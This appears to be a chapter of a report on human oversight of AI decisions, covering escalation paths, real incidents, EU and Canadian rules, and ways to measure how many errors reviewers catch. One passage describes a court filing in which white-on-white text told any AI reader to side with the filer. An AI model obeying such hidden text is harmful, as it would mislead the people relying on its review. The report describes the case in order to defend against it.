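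Ordinary disagreement between scorers is a less convincing explanation for the third-grade results of 2025. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores, compared with 35% of all its submissions. Nearly 40% of the third-grade scores rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted received higher scores. Districts may have picked the most obvious mistakes, but they presumably did that in other grades too. Such a large difference in one grade suggests a problem with how its tests were first scored, and confidence estimates for individual answers are poorly suited to finding that kind of problem.

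In July 2025 a court sided with the state in a lawsuit that districts brought partly over computer scoring. The judge reasoned that a rescore shows whether the computer and a person agree, but not which one is right. That objection is fair when the scores differ by one point, but harder to apply when they differ by four.

A separate correction in September 2026 raised the scores of about 27,200 students. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that the correction involved very short typed answers that the engine had not scored, so it is not evidence against the engine.

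### How a teacher found the Massachusetts error

In 2025 an AI system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in MCAS, the Massachusetts school tests. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a teacher in Lowell discovered in July, when schools were checking preliminary results, that some scores did not match the essays. A district official reread three of the essays and found that two scores were off by one or two points, while the third essay had received zero out of seven and deserved a six. The state blamed a temporary technical fault, and its contractor rescored the affected essays.

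People were also scoring 10% of the essays as a check on the AI. If that sample was random and the fault was already present, it should have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. But 140 more disagreements among 75,000 double-scored essays would have raised the disagreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to miss. If a fixed rule had sent every gap of four or more points between the AI and the human scorer to a supervisor, an essay like the one in Lowell would have stood out as soon as a person scored it.

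## After the flag: who receives a doubtful case and who can stop the action

The Massachusetts scores changed because the teacher's doubt reached an official who could reread the essays and a contractor who could rescore them. If a flag reaches no one with the power to review or correct the result, the error remains, however well the trigger works.

### The parts of an escalation path

Suppose a city's housing office uses an AI system to review rent support. On Tuesday the system concludes that a family's income has doubled and recommends stopping Friday's payment. A clerk suspects that it counted one payslip twice, but clerks can't overrule it. To settle the doubt before Friday, the office needs seven things:

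| Part | In the housing office | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | The duty officer, or a named deputy | The flag goes to a shared inbox, where everyone expects someone else to open it |
| Evidence | The payslips, the system's figure and the clerk's reason for doubting it | The officer gets only the system's summary |
| Deadline | Noon on Thursday | The officer answers on Monday |
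| Authority to stop | The officer can overrule the system | The officer agrees with the clerk but needs approval from another department |
| Interim rule | Payments continue until the officer decides | The payment stops while the case waits |
| Answer to the sender | The clerk learns the decision and the reason | The clerk hears nothing and stops reporting doubts |
| Record | The office logs the flag, the decision and the times | Nobody notices the same mistake in 40 other claims |

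With the payslips, the duty officer can make an independent check instead of a primed one.

The interim rule is easy to overlook, but it determines what happens whenever the officer is late. Continuing payments is the safer rule here, because the city can try to recover an overpayment if the AI was right, while a family whose payments are wrongly stopped may miss its rent. In an emergency, however, waiting may be more dangerous than acting. The decision then has to come within minutes and reach everyone who might act on the first alarm.

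### The cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and some friends waited for a ride home. Software from Omnilert was scanning the school's camera footage for guns. As Matthews explains in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026), Omnilert's staff review possible guns first and forward some of them to the school district. The district's safety office then either validates the alert and notifies the police, or cancels it. Principals receive alerts and cancellations only for information.

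The official sequence comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
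| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that armed police handcuffed and searched Allen. In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen recalls about eight police cars and officers pointing guns at him.

The human reviewers correctly rejected the alert in about two minutes, even though the software had put the chance of a gun at 90%, according to a later lawsuit. But the police still arrived 17 minutes after the alert was cancelled.

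The Baltimore Banner describes what Maryland's inspector general for education found about those 17 minutes. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came in a separate text message, which anyone zooming in on a phone could overlook. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

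The failure went beyond one person missing a text message. The principal's report then passed through the school's police officer and the precinct, and apparently neither established whether the safety office had validated the alert. The police department already had the answer, because its own facilitator had helped to cancel the alert. Ten of the 15 people who received the Omnilert notification worked for the police.

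The claim also lost context as it was passed on. The first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", with no mention that the claim came from software or that three people had rejected it.

The safety office could cancel an alert, but the inspector general warned that the district loses control once the police are involved. A cancellation should therefore go to everyone who can still start or continue the action, including the dispatcher.

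The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators. Staff had told investigators that in-person training took place before the system went live, but the district provided no attendance logs, so the investigators could not confirm it.

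Training alone is a weak fix, because it depends on the next principal remembering the procedure while looking at what might be a gun. A better display would show "cancelled" across the image. The police could also call the safety office before sending armed officers, but they would need a rule for when nobody answers, and in a real emergency they would probably have to go anyway.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The district did have a protocol, and its safety office followed it, but the protocol didn't stop someone outside that office from setting off a police response.

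A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that officers searched the building and found no weapon. The article doesn't establish whether the safety office had validated the alert. Even a good review will miss some false alarms, so officers on their way to a school should know when a report began with software.

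### A chatbot's mistake at Air Canada

An escalation path can also reach a person who doesn't fix the error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel.

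Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the answer. An employee admitted the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so the airline could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund. Moffatt had to take the case to the tribunal, which awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The airline had someone to receive the case, good evidence and a record of the fault, but the customer also needed someone able and willing to honour the chatbot's answer. A company could let its front-line staff do this up to a fixed amount, say $1,000, and send only larger claims to a manager.

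### Too many alerts

The Kenwood principal acted on an alert that had already been cancelled, but when most alerts are false, the more common danger is that people stop acting on them. Baltimore County's inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police, which is fewer than one call for every 1,000 objects flagged.

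Matthews points out that these figures don't show that more than 99% of alerts were false positives, as the students claim, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But a principal who gets the unfiltered alerts will still learn that they almost never matter.

Doctors have had the same trouble with drug warnings for decades. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many overrides were reasonable, since a doctor may know about an interaction and prescribe both drugs anyway. Penda's low response to red alerts is harder to excuse because the expert panel judged most of the advice sound.

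Interrupting people less can help. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two American hospitals. One showed all its interaction alerts the same way, while the other sorted them by severity and interrupted clinicians only for the more serious ones. Clinicians accepted 29% of the alerts at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, partly because the tiered system blocked those orders outright. Other differences between the two hospitals may also have contributed to the results.

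For an AI checker, this suggests reserving pop-ups for errors that could do serious harm, listing the rest where staff can read them later, and sending each alert only to people who need to act on it. At Kenwood, the principal could have received the alert after the safety office validated it, although a principal in the building might then learn of a real gun two minutes late.

### Emergency teams and the MERIT trial

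The best trial of an escalation rule comes from hospitals and did not involve AI. *Rapid response systems* describes the problem the hospitals were trying to solve, which was that nurses recorded that a patient was getting worse but had no power to act on it. The case then moved up through levels of seniority, sometimes for hours or days. In 1989, Liverpool Hospital in Sydney introduced a medical emergency team that ward staff could call directly.

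*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) describes a trial that randomly assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team and 11 to carry on as before. Staff in the first group had four months of preparation before the six-month study period. They could call the team if a patient met set criteria, such as a pulse below 40 or above 140, or if they were seriously worried for any other reason.

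Staff called an emergency team 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new system, compared with 3.1 times in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.31 per 1,000 with the system and 5.86 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

One likely reason is that staff often didn't call. The team had visited only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. This figure may understate how often staff called, because it leaves out patients whose treatment by the team kept them out of intensive care.

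The criteria were also a poor trigger. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)* notes that fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care had met them. Together, the two figures mean that fewer than 15% of those patients both met the criteria and had a visit from the team. The same critique offers another explanation for the result. In both groups of hospitals, about 90% of the patients who met the criteria were referred to intensive care staff anyway, so a new route may have had little to add.

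Later studies suggest that more calls, or earlier ones, would have helped. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* covers one hospital that spent 12 months preparing its staff. The hospital had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times the rate in MERIT, and long-term deaths fell. Longer preparation may explain some of the higher call rate, but patients recovering from major surgery are also more likely than the average patient to need an emergency team.

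*The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* reanalysed the MERIT data and found fewer serious events in hospitals where a larger share of calls came early. However, it defined an early call as one not associated with a cardiac arrest or death. A hospital with fewer arrests would therefore tend to have a larger share of "early" calls even if its staff called no sooner.

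The measured rate of failure to call also depends on which patients a study counts. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found such failures in 22.1% of 285 cases at a Portuguese hospital, far below MERIT's 70%. But they included only cases in which someone eventually called the team, so their sample left out patients for whom nobody ever called.

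### Martha's Rule

England has given patients and their families the right to escalate too. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after hospital staff failed to respond to her family's concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, which hospitals began introducing in 2024, staff ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse. Patients, relatives and staff can call for an urgent review if they think nobody is responding to a deterioration, and staff can ask for a different team to do it.

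NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026:

| Caller | Calls | Share that concerned acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 1,930 led to a change in treatment on the ward and 574 to a transfer or a referral to specialists. Many of the other calls were also useful because they exposed delayed tests, medication problems and poor communication.

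Hospitals calculate early warning scores from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. From June 2025, NHS England recorded whether the patient's score before a call would have triggered a review. In 81% of the deterioration calls with a recorded score, it would not have. More than two-thirds of those calls still led to a transfer or a change in treatment. So people noticed problems that the scores had missed, which is a good reason to let staff and customers escalate an AI-generated claim that the software rates as safe.

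These counts can't show how many patients the rule saved, because there is no comparison group. Without a call, some of the 574 patients would still have moved to another ward or seen a specialist, perhaps an hour later. The data also leave out patients who deteriorated but whom nobody called about, so they can't show how often the route fails. NHS England advises caution with the figures, which it did not collect for comparing escalation tools.

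Official descriptions sometimes present the results more favourably than the data support. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) calls the 524 transfers up to February "potentially life-saving interventions". Of the 574 listed in the detailed table for the period to March, 200 were transfers to intensive or high-dependency care, 203 were referrals to specialists or moves to a specialist ward, and 78 were "other".

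The figures are better evidence about workload, and they give little reason to fear that an open phone line would overwhelm a hospital's staff. In March 2026 the 216 reporting sites received 1,180 calls, or between five and six each on average. Monthly calls had risen to 1,678 by July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts received 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no additional clinical staff. A three-year national evaluation began in July 2026.

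### Why people keep doubts to themselves

Martha's parents blame their daughter's death on hierarchy, poor communication and some doctors' resistance to being challenged, and they see the staff calls as evidence that these problems affect hospital care every day. The calls do suggest that clinically trained people sometimes can't get a response through the usual channels. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* adds that nurses' seniority and experience may affect how readily they call an emergency team. Workload probably matters too, because busy nurses also skipped double-checks, and writing up a doubtful case takes time.

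Fear of blame is harder to measure. Under Martha's Rule, staff calls were twice as likely as family calls to concern acute deterioration. This could be because staff have clinical training, or because they are reluctant to call until the case is clear. If a manager criticises a clerk for raising a doubt that turns out to be wrong, the clerk will want more evidence before raising the next one. Fear of blame can also lead people to escalate unnecessarily. A principal would be criticised far more for ignoring a picture of a real gun than for calling the police about a bag of crisps mistaken for one.

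The remedy with the most evidence is a direct route that skips the chain of command. In MERIT, such a route nearly tripled emergency calls but did not measurably improve outcomes. The staff line in Martha's Rule is similar, though no trial has tested it. An organisation using AI could let any employee briefly hold an action, such as a payment, without a supervisor's approval. A named person would then have to confirm or lift the hold before it expired.

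Even a direct route won't help people who don't know about it or find it hard to use. Only 32% of the 2,047 people surveyed for the interim evaluation of Martha's Rule had heard of the rule, and awareness was higher among those with more education and income. The evaluation, which studied three hospital sites in depth, also found barriers for people who are isolated, have a cognitive impairment or struggle with the language. Someone whose rent support depends on an AI system's reading of a payslip may face several of these barriers, so the decision letter should give a phone number that a person answers.

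The evaluation also found that hospitals needed to tell patients more clearly what they had done after a call. The clerk in the housing office should likewise be told what was done after a flag. A reply such as "You were right, the system counted the March payslip twice" takes a minute to write, and the clerk then knows what to look for in the next claim.

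## How organisations and governments write the safeguards into rules

The housing office in the earlier example could design its own escalation path. Other organisations have less choice, because a law or government directive specifies who must oversee an AI system and what records to keep. The European Union's rules focus on the people who watch a system while it runs. Canada's rules for its federal government also require experts to examine many systems before launch.

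### The EU's oversight duties

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The current wording of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate, those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

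The duty to make overruling possible is useful because someone can see an error and still have no power to correct it, as happened to the clerk in the housing office. Making people aware of automation bias is a weaker safeguard, since general warnings did little to help the clinicians who read chest X-rays.

The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has its own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

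For most high-risk systems, these articles don't require a second reviewer or a source for each claim. They also don't require the reviewer to reach an answer before seeing the system's output. An organisation could therefore comply with a single check by someone who has already seen the system's answer.

None of these duties applies yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

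Many existing systems will not have to comply by December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an Annex III system already on the market before then comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore keep an older system outside the rules for years by leaving it mostly unchanged. This gives companies a reason to avoid major redesigns, including those that reviewers might need to spot the system's errors.

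### Two people for one match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera with a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

This wording allows something weaker than an independent double-check, because two people can work separately and still both start from the match that the software proposed. An explanatory passage in the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. A stronger check would place the proposed face among several similar ones, hide the software's choice, and ask each person to pick the match or reject them all.

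Another gap is that the paragraph requires "at least two" reviewers, so it doesn't stop an office from asking a third if one of the first two refuses to confirm a match. Suppose the software proposes 50 wrong matches and each reviewer independently confirms 20% of them. The first two reviewers would both confirm 2 of the 50. If a third reviewer settled every disagreement, about 5 would be confirmed. An office that wants the full benefit of a second reviewer should treat one refusal as a reason to stop, or at least send the case to someone senior with both reviewers' reasons.

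The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This large exception may remove the second check where it is most needed, because mistakes in these areas can deprive people of their liberty or their right to stay in a country.

Police do face another control when they use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They need authorisation, either in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They don't need it to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts directly linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. However, this escalation path settles whether the police may search, not whether the software has found the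 right person.

The Act requires more detailed records for biometric matches than for other uses. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. An auditor could use these details to repeat the comparison. But the log doesn't have to include each reviewer's answer or how long the reviewer took, so a careful confirmation and a careless one can leave the same entry. Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short if the person affected learns of a mistake a year later.

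### Canada's four impact levels

Since April 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* for new systems. It covers software that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. How much checking a system needs depends on the department's own answers to a questionnaire.

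The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes how the scoring works. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that gets at least 80% of the points for those measures can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final percentage determines the level:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
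|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Typical effects | Brief and reversible | Short-term and probably reversible | Ongoing and hard to reverse | Permanent |
| Expert review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | No special approval | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

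The software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the higher ones. These rules, like the approvals in the table, come from the directive's 2023 text. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

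A small difference in the score can change which approval a system needs. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which puts it at Level III. With the 15% deduction, it scores 45% and drops to Level II, where it no longer needs the deputy head's approval. The deduction rewards departments for planning safeguards, but it can also reduce outside scrutiny before anyone knows whether those safeguards work.

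The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. A department that has not worked out how a wrong decision would affect people could therefore get a lower impact level, and face fewer checks, than one that has. Counting unknown answers as high risk would be safer and would give departments a reason to find the answers.

### Experts who review the system before launch

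The expert review has stronger protections for independence than Article 14. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest, such as earlier work on the system, and any use of generative AI in the review. It recommends choosing experts from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Reviewers normally need at least five years' relevant experience. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live.

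The experts review a system rather than its individual decisions. They spend perhaps one to three months examining the questionnaire, the data and the test results, and the guide does not expect them to reproduce the system's outputs. They might find that the system was tested on the wrong group of people, but they can't catch errors it makes after the review, such as counting a payslip twice the following year.

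The experts cannot stop a launch. Their report goes to the senior official responsible for the programme, and the department prepares a response, in which it can reject their recommendations with reasons. Publishing the report puts some pressure on the department, since anyone can compare the experts' warnings with what it did about them. That pressure is weaker when the department publishes only a summary, which it helps to write.

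The two sets of rules compare as follows:

| | EU: most high-risk systems | EU: remote biometric identification | Canada: federal decisions about clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | People assigned by the deployer | At least two people for each match, with exceptions | Experts before launch at Levels II to IV; an official for each decision at the higher levels |
| Must the check be independent? | No | The two must verify separately, but may start from the same match | Experts must have no unresolved conflict of interest; Level IV needs two independent reports |
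| Is a source required for each claim? | No | No, but the log identifies the database and the matched input | No, but a refusal at the higher levels must come with an explanation |
| Who can stop the action? | The assigned overseer | The overseer, or reviewers who refuse to confirm | The official who makes the final decision, where there is one |
| Proof of checking | Automatic logs | Logs that identify the verifiers | Published assessments and reviews, and documented decisions |

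Neither set of rules contains a true citation requirement. Canada's duty to explain a refusal comes closest, because a family that learns which income figure the department used can compare it with their payslips.

### Can an overseer do the job?

In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green argued that people can't do the job that human oversight rules give them, and that such rules can legitimise flawed systems. Having a reviewer makes a system look safe enough to adopt, even if the reviewer catches little.

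A rule that requires human review can do harm, even when reviewers catch some errors, if it leads an agency to buy software it would otherwise reject. Suppose staff who assess claims by hand get 30 of every 1,000 wrong, and an agency is considering software that gets 50 wrong. The agency would normally reject it, but the rules require a person to review each decision, and the agency assumes that reviewers will catch 80% of the errors, leaving only 10. It buys the software. If the reviewers actually catch 20%, 40 errors remain, and claimants are worse off than before.

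In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) cites Bainbridge's much older observation that automation leaves people with the tasks they are worst at: watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. Naito also cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they have little control over. A clerk who must approve 200 recommendations a day is in that position, because each mistake is recorded under the clerk's name.

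The experiments on automation bias support much of Green's premise, though "can't" is too strong for some tasks. Beck's reviewers were good at spotting garbled numbers but missed most of the errors that depended on the accounting rules. An oversight rule is therefore easier to defend when it requires a person to compare a figure with a document than when it requires them to judge whether the output is sound overall. The agency in the example could have avoided its mistake by measuring what share of errors the reviewers caught before it bought the software.

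The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and has proposed building distrust into the institutions that oversee AI, so that safety doesn't depend on one person's vigilance. Some rules already do this to a degree. Canada checks for conflicts of interest because a department may be too generous to its own project, and the EU requires outside authorisation for police searches because investigators may be too keen to search. Neither rule tests the overseers themselves, though, and reviewers with no conflict of interest can still miss errors.

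Officials' decisions to overrule a system also need scrutiny. Officials might accept advice that fits what they already believe about a claimant and reject advice that doesn't. The override rate alone would not reveal this. Staff who overrule 10% of recommendations may seem healthily sceptical, even if nearly all their changes go against one group.

The Government of Canada's proposed *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have departments document overrides, client complaints and unexpected effects, and use these records to correct problems. If departments also recorded the reason for each override and what happened afterwards, an auditor could see whether officials were correcting the software's errors or adding their own.

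### When there is too much to review

Even a capable overseer needs time. Naito argues that oversight becomes nominal when the work persistently exceeds the time available for it:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items to review in a period, L is the time it takes to review one item properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. If V × L is greater than C, reviewers must skip some items or rush all of them.

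Suppose a public office receives 1,000 appeals a week and each takes 15 minutes to review. That is 250 hours of work, and its reviewers have 300 hours available. If people use AI to write more appeals and the number grows by 30% a year, the office would need 325 hours a week after one year and about 549 after three. At that point, reviewers would have only about eight minutes per appeal, but the office could still show that a competent person had reviewed every one.

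If the review workload grows 30% a year, hiring enough people to double the reviewers' time postpones the problem by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work can enter review at once, based on features that software can count, such as a document's length, with a waiting period for submissions above the limit.

The model is theoretical, and Naito assumed its growth rates instead of measuring them. It is meant for settings where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A hospital with a fixed number of patients may be able to keep up by training or hiring staff. But some evidence from work without AI supports the basic mechanism. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

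A waiting period would also be a poor remedy for the rent-support office, because a family facing eviction can't wait. Naito acknowledges that such delays raise problems of fairness and timely access. For urgent cases, it makes more sense to send only the doubtful or serious ones to an expert, in line with the cost formula for escalation.

### What "human review" can hide

Karl Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, would reject any risk assessment that lists "human review" as a safeguard without further detail. He argues in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that the phrase covers at least three separate controls: whether reviewers can see what matters, whether they can verify it, and whether their approval stays attached to the version the organisation finally uses.

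Each control can fail when used alone. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself hid white text on a white background in his court filings, mostly to instruct any AI system that read them to agree with him. The trick failed because the Connecticut court wasn't using AI to decide the matter. But in an office that did use AI, a person and an AI checker could read different text in the same file. Converting documents to plain text before either reads them would expose this particular trick.

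*Arbuckle v Tanner* shows that a document can look checked when it has not been. AI-generated court transcripts appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, although the transcriber had neither produced nor certified them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies, then contacted the transcriber. They needed the second transcript because rereading the filed one would not have revealed most of these errors, and they needed to ask the transcriber about the certificate.

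The third control failed in *JMOR Properties*, where the corrected draft never reached the court. That would still comply with a rule that requires only review.

Hopkins also wants organisations to count the work of checking. If AI saves ten minutes of drafting and an experienced colleague spends fifteen minutes checking the result, the organisation has lost five minutes and moved the work to someone whose time probably costs more. That can still be worthwhile if the final document is better.

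### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Governments also buy documents that contain AI errors. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered the Australian government a report that contained invented references, and later refunded part of its fee.

Rules like those in Canada and the EU would probably not have prevented this. The Canadian directive covers decisions and assessments about individual clients, so it does not apply to a consultant's policy report. The EU's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which would not usually include a general chatbot that helps to write a report. A government that relies on such rules can therefore check its benefits software closely and still base its benefits policy on a report that nobody has verified.

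For bought-in work, the contract has to supply the missing safeguards. Requiring the evidence before the final payment makes more sense than relying on a partial refund. The supplier could disclose where it used AI and deliver a completed citation form with the report. A partial refund gives the supplier some reason to be careful, but officials may have used the report before the refund is paid, and it doesn't help them identify which conclusions lack support.

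The buyer could then look up every reference in an index and read a random sample of the cited passages. If one citation in ten does not support its claim, a sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one faulty citation. If the rate is one in 50, the chance is only about 33%, so the buyer should also read the source behind every claim that a major decision depends on. The contract should set out what happens when a check fails. For example, the supplier might have to recheck the whole report at its own expense, using a different person.

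### Proof of checking and proof of fewer errors

Most of the records these rules require are evidence of compliance. They can show that an organisation appointed an overseer, trained that person and kept a log, but not whether fewer wrong claims got through. Nurses at the Sydney hospital completed most of the required double-checks without a clear reduction in errors.

The privacy association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that many organisations point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where a case goes next, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Such a record would have exposed the housing office's problem before any payment stopped, because the entry for what the clerk could decide would have been empty.

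Recording two names beside each face match would not show how well the reviewers perform. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 matches, 50 of them wrong. The reviewers in one office reject 40 of the wrong matches, while those in the other reject 5. Every match that either office acts on has two names beside it, so an inspector who looks only for the names will pass both offices.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems don't start until December 2027, so there can't yet be evidence that they reduce errors. That leaves a year in which organisations could record how often their current systems and reviewers are wrong. Without those figures, nobody will be able to tell whether a later improvement came from the new duties or from better software.

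Canada's directive has applied for longer, and it requires departments to monitor results and publish information on how effective their systems are. But a system can meet its targets for speed and cost while its reviewers miss most of its errors. Neither Article 14 nor the directive's 2023 text requires anyone to measure what share of errors the reviewers catch.

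## Measuring a checking step and deciding how much to keep

A wrong claim that a reviewer approved looks the same in an organisation's files as a right one, so the organisation can't tell from its ordinary records what share of errors reviewers catch. To find out, it has to plant errors, recheck some of the approved work, or compare what two reviewers found in the same work.

### Approval rates and completed checklists

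Companies often report how frequently professionals agree with their AI. Nolla Health, whose system prescribes acne treatments in Utah, reports more than 96% agreement, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions in Utah, told Deseret News (2026) that its treatment plans match physicians' plans 99% of the time.

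An approval rate depends both on how often the AI is right and on how often reviewers notice when it is wrong. If reviewers never reject a correct answer, all of these combinations produce 96% approval:

| Answers that are wrong | Share of errors that reviewers notice | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100% | 96% |
| 8% | 50% | 96% |
| 20% | 20% | 96% |

If the rate at which reviewers agree with the AI rises from 96% to 99%, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Also, not every disagreement is an error, since two doctors can reasonably choose different creams for the same patient.

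A completed checklist shows only that someone ticked the boxes. If managers set a target for completed checklists, staff can meet it by ticking the boxes faster. A more useful measure would be how many completed checklists came with drafts that still contained a deliberately planted error.

### Planting errors

To measure a catch rate directly, an office can take drafts that an expert has verified, plant one error in each, and put them in the reviewers' normal queue. The errors should copy ones the office's AI system makes, including omissions, which are easy to plant by deleting a line. After the reviewer decides, the software restores the correct version before anyone acts on the draft. The office should tell staff that it plants errors, but not where.

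If reviewers flag 16 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. If they flag 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%.

The measured catch rate depends heavily on which errors the office plants. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, planted five kinds of wrong figure in short financial briefs and had an AI model review them with a limited number of lookups in the source. The model caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company, but only between 44% and 67% of each of the other four kinds, such as figures from an earlier period.

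Planting many errors also raises the error rate, and people find a larger share of errors when errors are common. If the AI makes 5 errors in 1,000 claims and the office plants 5 more, reviewers still work under fairly realistic conditions, but the office needs 20,000 claims to collect results on 100 planted errors. A small office may have to plant errors more densely and accept that its real catch rate is probably lower than the measured one.

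### Rechecking a random sample

The office can also have a second reviewer independently recheck a random sample of approved claims. Unlike a seeded-error test, this measures errors the AI system really makes.

Suppose reviewers go through ten batches like the one in the earlier example, catching 400 errors and passing 9,220 claims. A recheck of 300 passed claims finds 3 errors, or 1%. This suggests that about 92 errors got through and that the catch rate was 400/492, or 81%. But the confidence interval for that 1% runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the catch rate could be from about 60% to 95%.

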